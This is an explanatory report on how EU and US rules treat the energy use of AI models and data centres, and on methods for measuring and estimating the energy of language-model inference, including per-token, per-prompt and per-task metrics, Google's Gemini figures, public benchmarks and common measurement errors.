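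Neither route has produced a usable method. SDIA, an alliance that promotes sustainable digital infrastructure, pointed out that the Commission sent its request in May 2023, months before lawmakers had finished the Act. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator for networks and energy, states in *Energy and resource efficiency* that the standards bodies have not delivered the energy standards, so the detailed documentation requirements remain undefined.

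Until the Commission sets a method for measuring energy use, each provider describes its own, with a recommended length of 100 words. One provider may count only the energy used by the accelerators and another that of the whole building, so their figures could differ widely even if both report honestly.

In April and May 2026, the Commission consulted AI developers for a study of energy use in both training and operation. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the study should support a measurement framework for the AI Act and a possible energy and emissions label for AI. Article 112 requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028 on progress with the energy standards and to assess whether binding measures are necessary. A label could be introduced earlier, but the Act does not require one.

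### What a data-centre operator must report

Data-centre operators have a heavier reporting burden than model providers. The EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive in 2023 to cover data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Four racks of recent AI servers, at roughly 130 kilowatts each, exceed that threshold. Member states have to write the directive into their own law, and national authorities enforce it.

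Data centre operators must send information and performance indicators to a European database, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2026). They file by 15 May each year, and the data include energy and water use, waste heat reuse and the share of renewable energy. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details.

The public sees much less than data centre operators submit. The European Commission publishes only aggregated data in an online dashboard, so a reader can learn about a country's data centres but not about the site that serves a particular chatbot. Even the unpublished figures would not show what a single model uses, because they cover whole sites, and one site may host a language model, a bank's records and a video service on the same electricity meter.

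On 21 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a public rating label for individual data centres. The first labels should appear in 2027, according to *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have two months to object and can ask for an extension. Operators can check the EU's Official Journal to see whether the label has become law.

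The Commission's March 2026 draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), bases the energy class on PUE. Class A would cover sites with a PUE of 1.15 or less, class B those up to 1.25, and class C those up to 1.35. Linklaters reports in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* that the Commission revised the draft in July, so the final bands may differ.

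Uptime Intelligence, in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), objected that the label ignores the efficiency of the computing equipment. This is a serious objection for AI. Suppose one data centre has a PUE of 1.1 but its old, half-idle servers need 2 kilowatt-hours to do a job, while another has a PUE of 1.3 and busy new servers that need 1 kilowatt-hour. The first uses 2.2 kilowatt-hours in total and the second 1.3, but under the draft bands the first would get an A and the second a C.

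The EU does not yet set a minimum efficiency for data centres. The Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027 and is taking comments until 14 December 2026 (European Commission, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). Lawmakers would then have to agree on the proposal, which usually takes more than a year.

Operators also have a duty that applies to any large energy user. Companies using more than 10 terajoules a year must have an energy audit and publish an action plan, according to *Data centres are becoming Europe's most-disclosed infrastructure* in the newsletter csoconnect. Ten terajoules is about 2,800 megawatt-hours, the annual use of a data centre drawing 320 kilowatts around the clock, so the duty covers nearly every operator that already reports to the database.

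### National and American rules

Member states can set stricter rules than the directive. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, sets efficiency limits for data centres of 300 kilowatts or more. Sites that open from July 2026 must reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years, and older sites must reach 1.3 by 2030. The parties that formed the German government in 2025 agreed to cut the act back towards what EU law requires, so its current text may differ.

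The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's energy item, but some states have disclosure laws that indirectly cover AI companies. California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act of 2023 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Reporting starts in 2026 with emissions from the companies' own fuel and purchased electricity, and expands to their supply chains in 2027. Each company reports one total for the whole company, so nobody can work out a chatbot's share from it. Business groups have challenged the law in court.

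A 2025 Texas law requires very large new electricity users to give their utility information about matters such as backup generators. It is meant to keep the grid reliable, and it belongs with the rules on siting and electricity bills. Neither state's law requires disclosure of how much energy a model uses.

### What falls to the deployer

The AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from most of the industry. A company that puts a chatbot on the market under its own name is the "provider" of an AI system, even if another company made the model. A "deployer" is anyone who uses the system for work. A company that builds a chatbot and runs it on its own website can be both. The Act doesn't require providers or deployers to measure or report the energy used by an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

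Model providers must give companies that build on their models the information in Annex XII, which includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence and maximum input size. Energy use is not on the list, so deployers have no right to that information under the Act. The Commission could add it fairly easily, because Article 53 lets it amend Annex XII by delegated act "in light of evolving technological developments", though opponents could argue that demand for energy figures is not a technological development.

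Article 95 is the part of the Act that comes closest to covering a deployer's choices. It requires the AI Office and member states to facilitate voluntary codes of conduct with clear objectives and performance indicators, and it suggests minimising environmental impact through the efficient design, training and use of AI as one subject. A single deployer can write such a code. An organisation that has signed the Montréal Declaration could use one to attach numbers to its commitment, which the declaration does not do. No authority checks whether companies follow these codes, although the Commission must evaluate their effect by August 2028.

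Providers of high-risk systems face stricter rules. SDIA notes that they must report serious incidents to the authorities, including serious harm to the environment. This rule covers accidents, so high electricity use would not trigger it.

Large deployers may also have to count AI in their general sustainability reports. EU lawmakers recently narrowed the corporate reporting rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Those companies report emissions from purchased services, including AI subscriptions, where the emissions are material. AI is a small source for most of them, so their reports are unlikely to list it separately.

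### Standards for measuring

A technical standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Standards matter here because the law does not yet specify a method. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many standards jointly, and ITU and national bodies such as France's AFNOR publish others.

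| Document | What it obliges a company that adopts it to do | What it only recommends | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on managing AI within an organisation | Run a documented process for assessing the effects of its AI systems | Considering environmental sustainability among those effects | Certification bodies, for companies that want a certificate |
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 (2025), on the environmental sustainability of AI | Nothing, because it is a technical report | Aspects and measures to consider over a system's life cycle | Nobody |
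| ISO/IEC 30134 series, on data-centre indicators | Calculate ratios such as PUE and water usage effectiveness in a set way | Reporting them regularly | Regulators, where a law uses the same indicators |
| ISO/IEC 21031 (2024), on software carbon intensity | Include energy, the grid's emissions and embodied emissions in one score | The unit of use that suits the software | The company, or an auditor it hires |
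| ITU-T L.1410, on life-cycle assessment of digital products and services | Follow set steps for counting impacts from manufacture to disposal | Ways to handle missing data | The company, or a reviewer it hires |
| AFNOR Spec 2314 (2024), on frugal AI | Justify the need for AI before claiming that a service is frugal | Good practices for reducing its impact | Usually the company itself |

A company can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without meeting any energy limit, because the standard covers how an organisation manages AI. An assessor given the certificate as evidence of sustainability should ask to see the impact assessment behind it.

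The Software Carbon Intensity method, published as ISO/IEC 21031, is the most directly usable for a language model. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, developed it around one formula:

SCI = (E × I + M) per R

E is the energy the software uses, I is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the electricity, M is the software's share of the hardware's embodied emissions, and R is the unit of use. Suppose 1,000 prompts use 0.5 kilowatt-hours on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and their share of the hardware's manufacture is 20 grams. The total is 220 grams, or 0.22 grams per prompt. Buying carbon offsets does not lower the score, so a company can lower it only by using less energy, using cleaner electricity or getting more work from its hardware.

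The foundation has extended the method to AI with separate scores for the company that builds a model and the one that uses it. This suits language models because deployers are scored on the impact of running the model, which they control, and not on training they didn't control. The foundation also suggests units of use for different systems, such as a token for a language model. But a score per token can favour a model that writes longer answers. Like the Montréal Declaration's energy clause, the method also gives a rate rather than a total.

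France's AFNOR Spec 2314, written by a working group with support from the French environment ministry, addresses both problems more directly. Under the spec, a service is frugal only if the company has shown that it needs AI rather than a less resource-intensive solution, the producer and customer have adopted good practices, and the intended uses aim to stay within the planet's limits. These conditions combine UNESCO's proportionality test with the Montréal Declaration's strong sustainability. Their weakness is that "aim to" again lets a company rely on good intentions, and a company usually judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

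ITU's recommendations are broader, covering telephones and networks as well as AI. They help in assessing a chatbot mainly by giving assessors a common list of life-cycle stages, so that a supplier can't omit manufacture or disposal unnoticed. Governments can make them binding by citing them in national law.

### One chatbot and the companies behind it

Suppose a Belgian furniture retailer puts a customer-service chatbot on its website under its own name. It pays an American model provider for access through an API (programming interface), and the provider runs the model in a large data centre in Ireland. The retailer, the model provider and the data-centre operator have different duties.

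The model provider must document the model's energy use because it offers the model on the EU market, regardless of where it trained the model. If it follows the code, it records the energy used in training and a benchmark of inference computation, and gives both to the AI Office on request. It doesn't have to give either figure to the retailer. Moving the service from Ireland to Virginia wouldn't change these duties.

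The data-centre operator must report the Irish site's energy and water use to the European database each year, and Irish authorities enforce this duty. The public sees the site's figures only as part of a total. The reporting duty depends on where the building is, so it would no longer apply if the provider moved the work to Virginia.

The retailer has no energy duty under the AI Act, but it must make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. A national authority supervises the retailer. Under the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office would do so instead if one company had made both the model and the chatbot, or if the chatbot were part of a very large online platform.

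The retailer's position would not normally change if it fine-tuned the model on its own product catalogue. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines set the indicative threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model, far more than a furniture retailer would use.

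The retailer can therefore comply with every law that applies to its chatbot without knowing how much energy the chatbot uses. If it has promised to be responsible about energy, it has to get the figure through its contract with the provider. The contract could require the provider to disclose the energy per prompt with its measurement boundary, the region where it serves the model, and any change of model or default settings that would alter the figure. The provider may refuse a small customer, which then has to measure or estimate the energy itself.

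## Measuring the energy of a model in service

Model providers that run their own servers can meter the machines that serve their model, and so can deployers that run an open model on hardware they own or rent. They need to choose a unit of service, decide which equipment to count, meter it under real load, add the energy used by idle machines and the building's overhead, and divide the total by the number of units served.

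Google has published the fullest example of measuring a model's energy use in service. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that run the Gemini assistant and reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in May 2025. A narrower method gave 0.10 Wh for the same prompt.

### Choosing the unit

Engineers usually report energy per token. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) explains why this metric appeals to data-centre operators. The same machines can produce very different amounts of output depending on how operators configure them, so power draw alone is a poor measure of useful work. Joules per token relates power draw to output, and operators can convert it into cost or carbon.

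The main objection, that a per-token figure favours longer answers, holds even for a single model. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, split the energy of a batch of requests into a fixed part, which includes reading the prompts, and a part that grows with each token of the answers:

E = E_fixed + N × E_step

In one test, a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, processed 16 requests at a time with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. When the answers grew from 10 to 512 tokens, energy per token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72, but the batch's total energy rose from 1,190 joules to 5,930. Those two measurements imply a fixed energy use of about 1,100 joules per batch, plus about 9.4 joules each time the batch generates one more token per answer. Longer answers spread the fixed energy over more tokens, so a company that rewards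 engineers for lower joules per token may end up encouraging longer answers that use more energy in total.

Long prompts inflate the energy measured per output token. In *From Prompts to Power*, Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025) measured OPT-30B, an older open model, writing 100 tokens. The answer took 0.0137 Wh after a 100-token prompt and 0.08 Wh after a 900-token prompt, so the energy per output token rose from about 0.5 joules to 2.9.

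Energy per token is most misleading for reasoning modes. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the open model Qwen 3 32B on ordinary chat with the same model on hard problems with reasoning turned on. Energy per token doubled, from 0.151 to 0.312 joules, while energy per response rose 23-fold, from 95 to 2,192 joules. The reasoning answers were eleven times longer, and the chip could fit only a quarter as many in a batch.

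Energy per token also does not measure answer quality. *Position* (2026) defends the metric but acknowledges this limitation, and recommends that researchers hold quality and service targets fixed and account for PUE and utilisation. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) also recommends using energy per token alongside accuracy. Under those conditions, the metric works well for comparing two settings of one model on the same requests, but it is a poor basis for choosing between models, partly because they split text into tokens differently.

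Energy per prompt accounts for differences in response length. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports energy per whole response for this reason, after finding that one model's answers averaged 36% longer than another's. But energy per prompt can understate the energy used to complete a task, because a user may need three attempts to get a usable answer and an agent may call a model dozens of times to carry out one instruction.

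Energy per finished task covers every model call, including failed attempts. A customer-service team would add up the energy of all these calls and divide by the number of enquiries it resolved. Suppose one model uses 0.2 Wh per prompt and takes five prompts to resolve an enquiry, while another uses 0.4 Wh and takes two. The second model uses twice as much energy per prompt but less per enquiry, 0.8 Wh against 1 Wh.

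Energy per correct answer is an even stricter measure when answers can be marked right or wrong. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, Yang and Armour found that a correct answer took from 0.54 to 815 Wh. Even among the 29 configurations that solved at least 80% of the problems, the range was 1.5 to 50 Wh, so a buyer who looks only at accuracy could choose a model that uses 33 times as much energy per correct answer as the most efficient one in that group.

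Watt-hours per correct answer can favor a model that few people would want. A model that is right 20% of the time at 0.1 Wh per attempt uses 0.5 Wh per correct answer, while one that is right 90% of the time at 0.9 Wh per attempt uses 1 Wh, so accuracy has to appear next to the energy figure. The measure also depends on reliable scoring. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) leaves out watt-hours per correct answer because its automatic scorer proved unreliable.

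### Fixing the boundary

Google counted the energy used by accelerators, their host machines' processors and memory, idle machines and the building's overhead. It also counted the smaller models that classify, rank and route prompts. A deployer whose chatbot passes every message through a safety filter should likewise count the filter's energy.

Google's measurement excludes outside networks, users' devices, data storage and training. It also excludes the network inside the data centre, whose energy Google judged negligible for text prompts. David Mytton, a researcher on sustainable computing, points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google gave no upper bound for that energy.

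Many researchers measure only the energy used by accelerators, often because they can't measure anything else. Caravaca et al. rented virtual machines, so they couldn't measure the energy used by the host's processors and memory. They justified the omission by citing an earlier study in which processors, memory and disks used about 12% of total energy. In Google's production fleet, processors and memory alone used 25%.

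A deployer in the same position can scale up its accelerator figure, but the choice of factor matters. Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score*, a public rating scheme, gives the general rule:

Total = (GPU + CPU + RAM + networking + storage) × PUE

According to Google's study, the scheme's suggested adjustments are an extra 30% for processors and memory and a PUE of 1.2, which together multiply the accelerator figure by 1.56. Google's own measurements give a multiplier of 1.72, and journalists at *MIT Technology Review* doubled the accelerator figure. With these methods, an accelerator figure of 0.2 Wh becomes 0.31, 0.34 or 0.40 Wh, respectively. An estimate towards the high end or above it suits smaller operators better, because Google's data centres have very low overhead and its traffic keeps its machines busy.

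### Metering under real load

The load on the server during metering usually matters more than the measurement boundary. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, serving 64 requests at a time instead of one cut the energy per output token by a factor of 43 to 47 on a single Nvidia H100 accelerator. A test on an otherwise empty server is therefore a poor guide to the energy use of a busy service. The prompts also need to be realistic, because their length affects how much energy batching saves. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that, for very short answers, a batch of 16 used 6.3 times less energy per token than a single request when prompts had 512 tokens, but only 1.17 times less when they had about 4,000.

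Google avoided the problem by metering its live service. It read the power that each machine drew at its power supply, and recorded how long each machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it sat idle. For each model, it added up the following over every machine and hour:

- Total = P_total × t_total × PUE
- Overhead = P_total × t_total × (PUE − 1)
- Idle = P_idle × t_idle
- Active = Total − Overhead − Idle
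- Active accelerators = Active × P_accel / P_total
- Active processors and memory = Active × P_host / P_total

P_total is the machine's average power, the sum of P_accel for the accelerators and P_host for the rest. P_idle is its power when idle, t_total is the time assigned to the model, and t_idle is the idle part of that time. Google then divided each result by the number of prompts in the same period. It metered for at least a day, so prompts only partly complete at the start or end had a negligible effect. A deployer whose traffic drops at weekends should meter for a full week.

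Suppose one server draws 6 kilowatts on average over 24 hours, 4.5 for its accelerators and 1.5 for everything else. It sits idle for six of those hours at 2 kilowatts, in a building with a PUE of 1.2, and answers 300,000 prompts:

- The total is 6 × 24 × 1.2 = 172.8 kWh, or 0.58 Wh per prompt.
- Overhead takes 28.8 kWh and idle time 12 kWh, which leaves 132 kWh of active use.
- The accelerators' share of active use is 99 kWh, or 0.33 Wh per prompt.

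If traffic halves and average power falls only to 5 kilowatts, total energy use becomes 144 kWh and each prompt uses 0.96 Wh. Energy per prompt can change with traffic even when the model and hardware stay the same, so a per-prompt figure should always be reported with the traffic level at which it was measured.

### Two figures for the same prompt

Google's narrow method imitates a typical laboratory test. It counts only the active accelerators in the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. The full method counts everything in the boundary across the whole fleet. The table gives both results in watt-hours for the median Gemini text prompt in May 2025.

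| Component | Narrow method | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory | 0.04 (not counted) | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 (not counted) | 0.02 |
| Building overhead | 0.01 (not counted) | 0.02 |
| **Reported figure** | **0.10** | **0.24** |

The boundary explains most of the gap. Measuring only the best sites with the full boundary would have given 0.17 Wh, so the choice of sites alone accounts for a 1.4-fold difference. A provider could quote 0.17 Wh, describe its boundary accurately, and still understate what an average prompt uses. An assessor should ask which sites and which days a figure covers.

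The 0.24 Wh figure covers text prompts in the Gemini app. It excludes images, video and Google's other AI products, such as the AI answers in its search engine. Mytton adds that Google rents some data centres from other companies, and it is unclear whether the study includes them. The Decoder, a news site about AI, objects that Google doesn't define a "typical" prompt or make clear whether the figure includes reasoning models.

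The missing prompt lengths are the most serious gap. Without them, nobody can tell whether another provider's figure of 0.4 Wh comes from a less efficient service or from longer answers. The percentiles and per-token figures Mytton asked for would largely fix this.

Google doesn't appear to have published a figure for energy per prompt more recent than May 2025. The highlights of its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) contain no such figure. A company web page that links to the report, *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, still uses the comparison between May 2024 and May 2025, which a footnote describes as a point-in-time analysis that nobody has independently verified. Press coverage relies on the same study. For example, Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, quoted its water estimate in November 2026. Google reported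 that energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year before May 2025, so a figure a year and a half old is weak evidence about today's service.

### Why a median cannot give a total

Google calculated its median energy per prompt in an unusual way, using each model's average. For each day, it ranked its models by average energy per prompt, from lowest to highest, and counted prompts along that ranking until it reached the middle one. It then reported the average for the model that served that prompt. Long and short prompts to the same model therefore count the same.

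Google chose a median because a small number of prompts use far more energy than the rest, as they involve many tokens or go to models with little traffic. These prompts raise the mean and make it fluctuate from month to month. The median is a fair choice for measuring the energy a typical user's prompt takes.

Multiplying the median by the number of prompts doesn't give total consumption, though. Suppose a service answers a million prompts a day. A small model answers 600,000 of them at 0.24 Wh each, a larger one answers 300,000 at 0.8 Wh, and a reasoning model answers 100,000 at 6 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh, and multiplying it by a million gives 240 kWh. The service uses 144 + 240 + 600 = 984 kWh, about four times as much, and the tenth of prompts that go to the reasoning model account for most of it.

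The median also misses changes in the energy-intensive part of the service. If the reasoning model's answers doubled in length and energy use, total use would rise to 1,584 kWh, but the median would stay at 0.24 Wh. If the small model's share fell from 60% to 45%, the median would jump to 0.8 Wh.

The mean doesn't have this problem, because multiplying it by the number of prompts gives the total energy. Google's method already produces the total energy and prompt count for each model, so the company could publish a mean without metering anything else. An assessor who gets only a median should ask for the total and the prompt count for the same period.

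### What public benchmarks measure

People who can't meter a live service often turn to benchmarks, which run models under set conditions. Four of them take quite different approaches. A University of Michigan team runs ML.ENERGY, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, publishes the AI Energy Score. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark developed by an industry consortium. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues) presents the newest of the four.

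| Benchmark | Load | Equipment in the main figure | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML.ENERGY | Full batches on a busy server | Accelerators | Chip's own sensors | Joules per response |
| AI Energy Score | One request at a time; 1,000 queries, run ten times | Accelerators | Chip's own sensors | Watt-hours per 1,000 queries, and one to five stars |
| MLPerf Power | Standard tasks with set accuracy and speed targets | Whole server, but not the building's cooling | External certified meter | Energy alongside performance |
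| TokenPowerBench | Whatever model, batch and prompt length the user sets | Accelerators, processors, memory and, where sensors allow, the whole server | Built-in sensors | Joules per token and per response, split into prefill and decode |

ML.ENERGY starts with a queue of requests and measures energy only in the *steady state*, when the batch is as large as the server's settings allow. It excludes the periods when the batch is filling or emptying because these are rare in a long-running, busy service. To estimate the energy per answer, it divides the steady-state energy by the number of tokens generated in that period, then multiplies by the average answer length in tokens. This estimate suits a service with constant heavy traffic but is too low for one whose traffic drops at night.

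The AI Energy Score tests every model with a batch size of one. This keeps conditions the same and makes the test easy to repeat, but the ranking may not hold in a busy service. In ML.ENERGY's tests, Phi-3 Small can use less energy than Phi-3 Mini in large batches, despite having nearly twice as many parameters, because Mini's cache takes three times as much memory and fewer requests fit on the chip. The score's star ratings are relative to the other models on the leaderboard, and Hugging Face recalculates them about every six months, so a model can lose a star without using any more energy.

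MLPerf Power has the most reliable instrument. Its inference rules require a certified external meter and set the measurement duration, sampling rate and accuracy. The results favour liquid-cooled servers, because the measurement includes an air-cooled server's fans but leaves out much of the cooling that the building supplies to a liquid-cooled one. Few companies take part, because power measurement is optional. The September 2025 round of MLPerf's inference tests received only two power submissions, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025).

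TokenPowerBench is the most useful of the four for a deployer with its own machines. It timestamps every power reading and matches it to prefill or decode, so a user can see whether long prompts or long answers account for the energy use. Niu and colleagues intend it to show how much energy a particular model uses on the user's own equipment, in contrast to MLPerf Power, which compares hardware on a standard task. It doesn't need an external meter, so it is cheaper but depends on built-in sensors.

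Google's study cites two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, that differ sixfold: about 580 and about 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt. The sources are almost certainly the AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY, because the other measurements that Google reviewed covered older models. Both focus on accelerator energy, so the measurement boundary can't explain much of the gap. Batching probably explains most of it, since one benchmark processes requests one at a time and the other processes many together. The benchmarks also use different prompts, which lead to answers of different lengths. Neither figure is wrong, but a deployer with heavy traffic should start from 0.28 Wh and one with light traffic from 1.7 Wh.

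### Common errors

Some errors come from the instruments. The built-in power sensor on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips samples only about a quarter of the running time, which leads to under-reported energy, according to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026). *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) cites tests against an external meter in which accounting for the gaps changed the measured energy by 35% on average, and by up to 65%. The same power reading from nvidia-smi, Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, is also a one-second average on newer chips but an instantaneous value on older ones, according to Nvidia documentation quoted in *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023).

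Data-centre chips also have a counter that adds up energy continuously. The difference between its readings at the start and end of a run is a better measure of the energy used than a series of power samples. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that most workstation and consumer chips lack this counter, and that nvidia-smi can wrongly suggest that a chip lacks it. The counter still relies on the chip's own sensor, so it makes sense to check it once against a wall meter.

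A common way to estimate energy without metering is to multiply the chip's rated maximum power by the running time. Chips serving language models rarely draw their maximum power, and in the ML.ENERGY tests this method nearly always overestimated energy use, by a factor of 4.1 in the worst case.

Comparing the calculated energy use of all models on a site with the electricity meter reading catches many of the remaining errors. The calculation multiplies each model's mean energy per prompt by its number of prompts and adds up the results. The table lists the errors that this check or a close look at the data can reveal.

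| Error | How it shows in the figures | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one request at a time for a busy service | The sum comes out far above the meter reading | Meter during normal traffic |
| Metering only the busiest hours | The sum falls short of the meter reading, and nights seem to use nothing | Include every hour for which machines are reserved |
| Subtracting idle power, as engineers do when comparing programs | A nearly empty server looks as efficient as a full one | Keep idle power in the total |
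| Leaving out safety filters, routing models or retries | Part of the metered energy belongs to no prompt | List every model that a request passes through |
| Applying PUE to a reading from the building's main meter | The sum exceeds the meter reading by the overhead percentage | Apply PUE only to energy metered at the machines |
| Counting energy and prompts over different periods | Energy per prompt jumps when traffic changes | Take both from the same hours |
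| Recording a failed sensor as zero | One machine or one run looks impossibly efficient | Log the source of each reading and treat zero as missing |
| Multiplying a median by the number of prompts | The sum falls well below the meter reading | Use the mean |

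## Estimating energy when the provider does not publish it

Most companies that put a language model in a product use it through a provider's API. They see token counts and a bill but can't measure the energy directly, so they have to estimate it. Published estimates for an ordinary chatbot prompt range from about 0.3 to 3 Wh, and much of that spread comes from different assumptions about how long the answer is and how busy the servers are. A deployer knows its own answer lengths, so it can do better than picking one of the published figures.

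### Estimating from the server up

Felipe Oviedo and seven colleagues at Microsoft set out the most useful method in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, which the journal *Joule* published in 2026. They start from a whole server and work out how much of its time one answer takes up:

E = (PUE / 3.6) × P × L / TPS

E is the energy per prompt in watt-hours, P is the server's average power in kilowatts, and L is the number of tokens in the answer. TPS is the number of tokens the server generates per second across all users. L / TPS is therefore one answer's share of the server's time in seconds. Multiplying it by P gives the energy in kilojoules, and dividing by 3.6 converts that to watt-hours.

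A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 accelerators draws at most 10.2 kilowatts. If it averages 70% of that, or 7.14 kilowatts, and writes 2,300 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes up 0.13 seconds of server time and uses 0.26 Wh. A PUE of 1.2 raises this to 0.31 Wh. The user waits much longer than 0.13 seconds because the server is writing many other answers at the same time.

The throughput, TPS, matters most and is the hardest number to find. Oviedo and colleagues took it from published tests of open models on fully loaded servers, then simulated 10,000 prompts, varying the answer length, the server's power and the PUE. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra), the median energy per prompt was 0.31 Wh when the median answer was 300 tokens long, and the middle half of results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.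 With a median answer of 5,000 tokens, typical of reasoning modes, the median energy rose to 3.91 Wh.

As with Google's median, multiplying 0.31 Wh by the number of prompts underestimates the total. The team's total for a billion short prompts works out at 0.73 Wh each, which is higher partly because it reflects the mean and partly because it includes a factor of 1.31 for quiet hours, networking and spare machines.

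The method does well on open models that other researchers have metered. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simulation gave 0.39 Wh, compared with 0.21 Wh in two sets of measurements, one of which the team had adjusted to the same number format. Most such measurements cover only the accelerators, so multiplying 0.21 by 1.72, Google's ratio of total to accelerator energy, gives 0.36 Wh, close to the estimate. Nobody outside the companies can run the same check on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose size and throughput are secret.

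The paper lists several limits. It models one busy server at a time and holds throughput constant for very long answers, although throughput falls in practice. It fixes the prompt at 500 tokens and excludes tool calls, images and video. All eight authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI services, and the conclusion that well-known estimates were 4 to 20 times too high suits their employer. The inputs are public, so anyone can rerun the calculation, but the paper contains no metered figures from Microsoft's own services.

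### How 3 watt-hours became 0.3

Alex de Vries published the 3 Wh figure in 2023. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) traces it to a calculation that assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output per prompt, on older Nvidia A100 chips running at full power. Few chatbot answers reach 2,000 tokens. If energy is proportional to output, assuming 500 tokens instead lowers the estimate by a factor of four, which explains part of the tenfold gap between the two estimates. Newer chips and a smaller assumed model account for much of the rest.

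Epoch AI estimated the energy that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, used to write a 500-token answer. It guessed that the model used 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, which makes 10¹⁴ operations for the answer. An H100 at full speed would finish these in 0.1 seconds, but Epoch AI assumed that the chip achieves 10% of that speed, so the answer takes one second. At 1,050 watts, including power for the rest of the server and the building, this comes to 0.3 Wh. Other plausible assumptions gave 0.1 to 4 Wh, but most people who cite the estimate leave out that range.

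In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison (2025)). He gave no method, and Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, complained that much was missing. Altman didn't say what counts as an average query, which models he included, or whether OpenAI had measured or estimated the figure.

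| Estimate | Prompt it describes | Assumed hardware and load | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | 4,000 tokens in, 2,000 out | A100 servers at full power | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, February 2025 | 500 tokens out | H100s at 70% of full power and 10% of full speed | 0.3 |
| Altman, June 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 0.34 |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 2026 | 500 tokens in, median of 300 out | Fully loaded H100 servers | 0.31 |

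The three figures close to 0.3 Wh fall short of independent confirmation because they describe different models and answers of different lengths. At Epoch AI's 500 tokens, the worked example above would give 0.52 Wh instead of 0.31. OpenAI's figure comes with no method to check, and its *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), a page for teachers updated in June 2026, cites Epoch AI's estimate instead of a measurement by OpenAI.

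### Response time

Because a deployer can time an API call, response time is one possible basis for estimating its energy use. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) used it in *How Hungry is AI?* to estimate the energy use of 30 models, including 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o prompt. They multiplied the API's response time by the power of the server they thought the model ran on, then divided by eight, the number of requests they assumed the server handled at once.

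The estimate depends largely on how many requests are assumed to share the server. Suppose a server draws 6 kilowatts and a reply takes 3.5 seconds. Each request accounts for 0.73 Wh if eight share the server and 0.18 Wh if 32 do. The reply takes 3.5 seconds in both cases, so the user can't tell from response time which figure applies.

The study's estimates for open models show how inaccurate this method can be. Jegham and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B uses 1.99 Wh for a 300-token answer, more than nine times the measured 0.21 Wh. The measurement boundary explains only about a factor of two. They also estimate 1.10 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.25 Wh for Llama 3.3 70B. These two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, so the difference reflects how quickly their hosts served them.

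Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, tested more carefully whether response time can be used to estimate energy. They used two small Mistral models that are available both as downloads and through an API. They measured the downloaded models' time and energy on six types of Nvidia chip, then timed the API. For the larger model, the API's time per token was close to that of the newer chips, and the researchers concluded that time per token is a reasonable proxy for energy. But they could measure energy only on their own machines. They acknowledge that a provider can split a model across several chips to answer faster, which uses extra power that can't be inferred from the response time.

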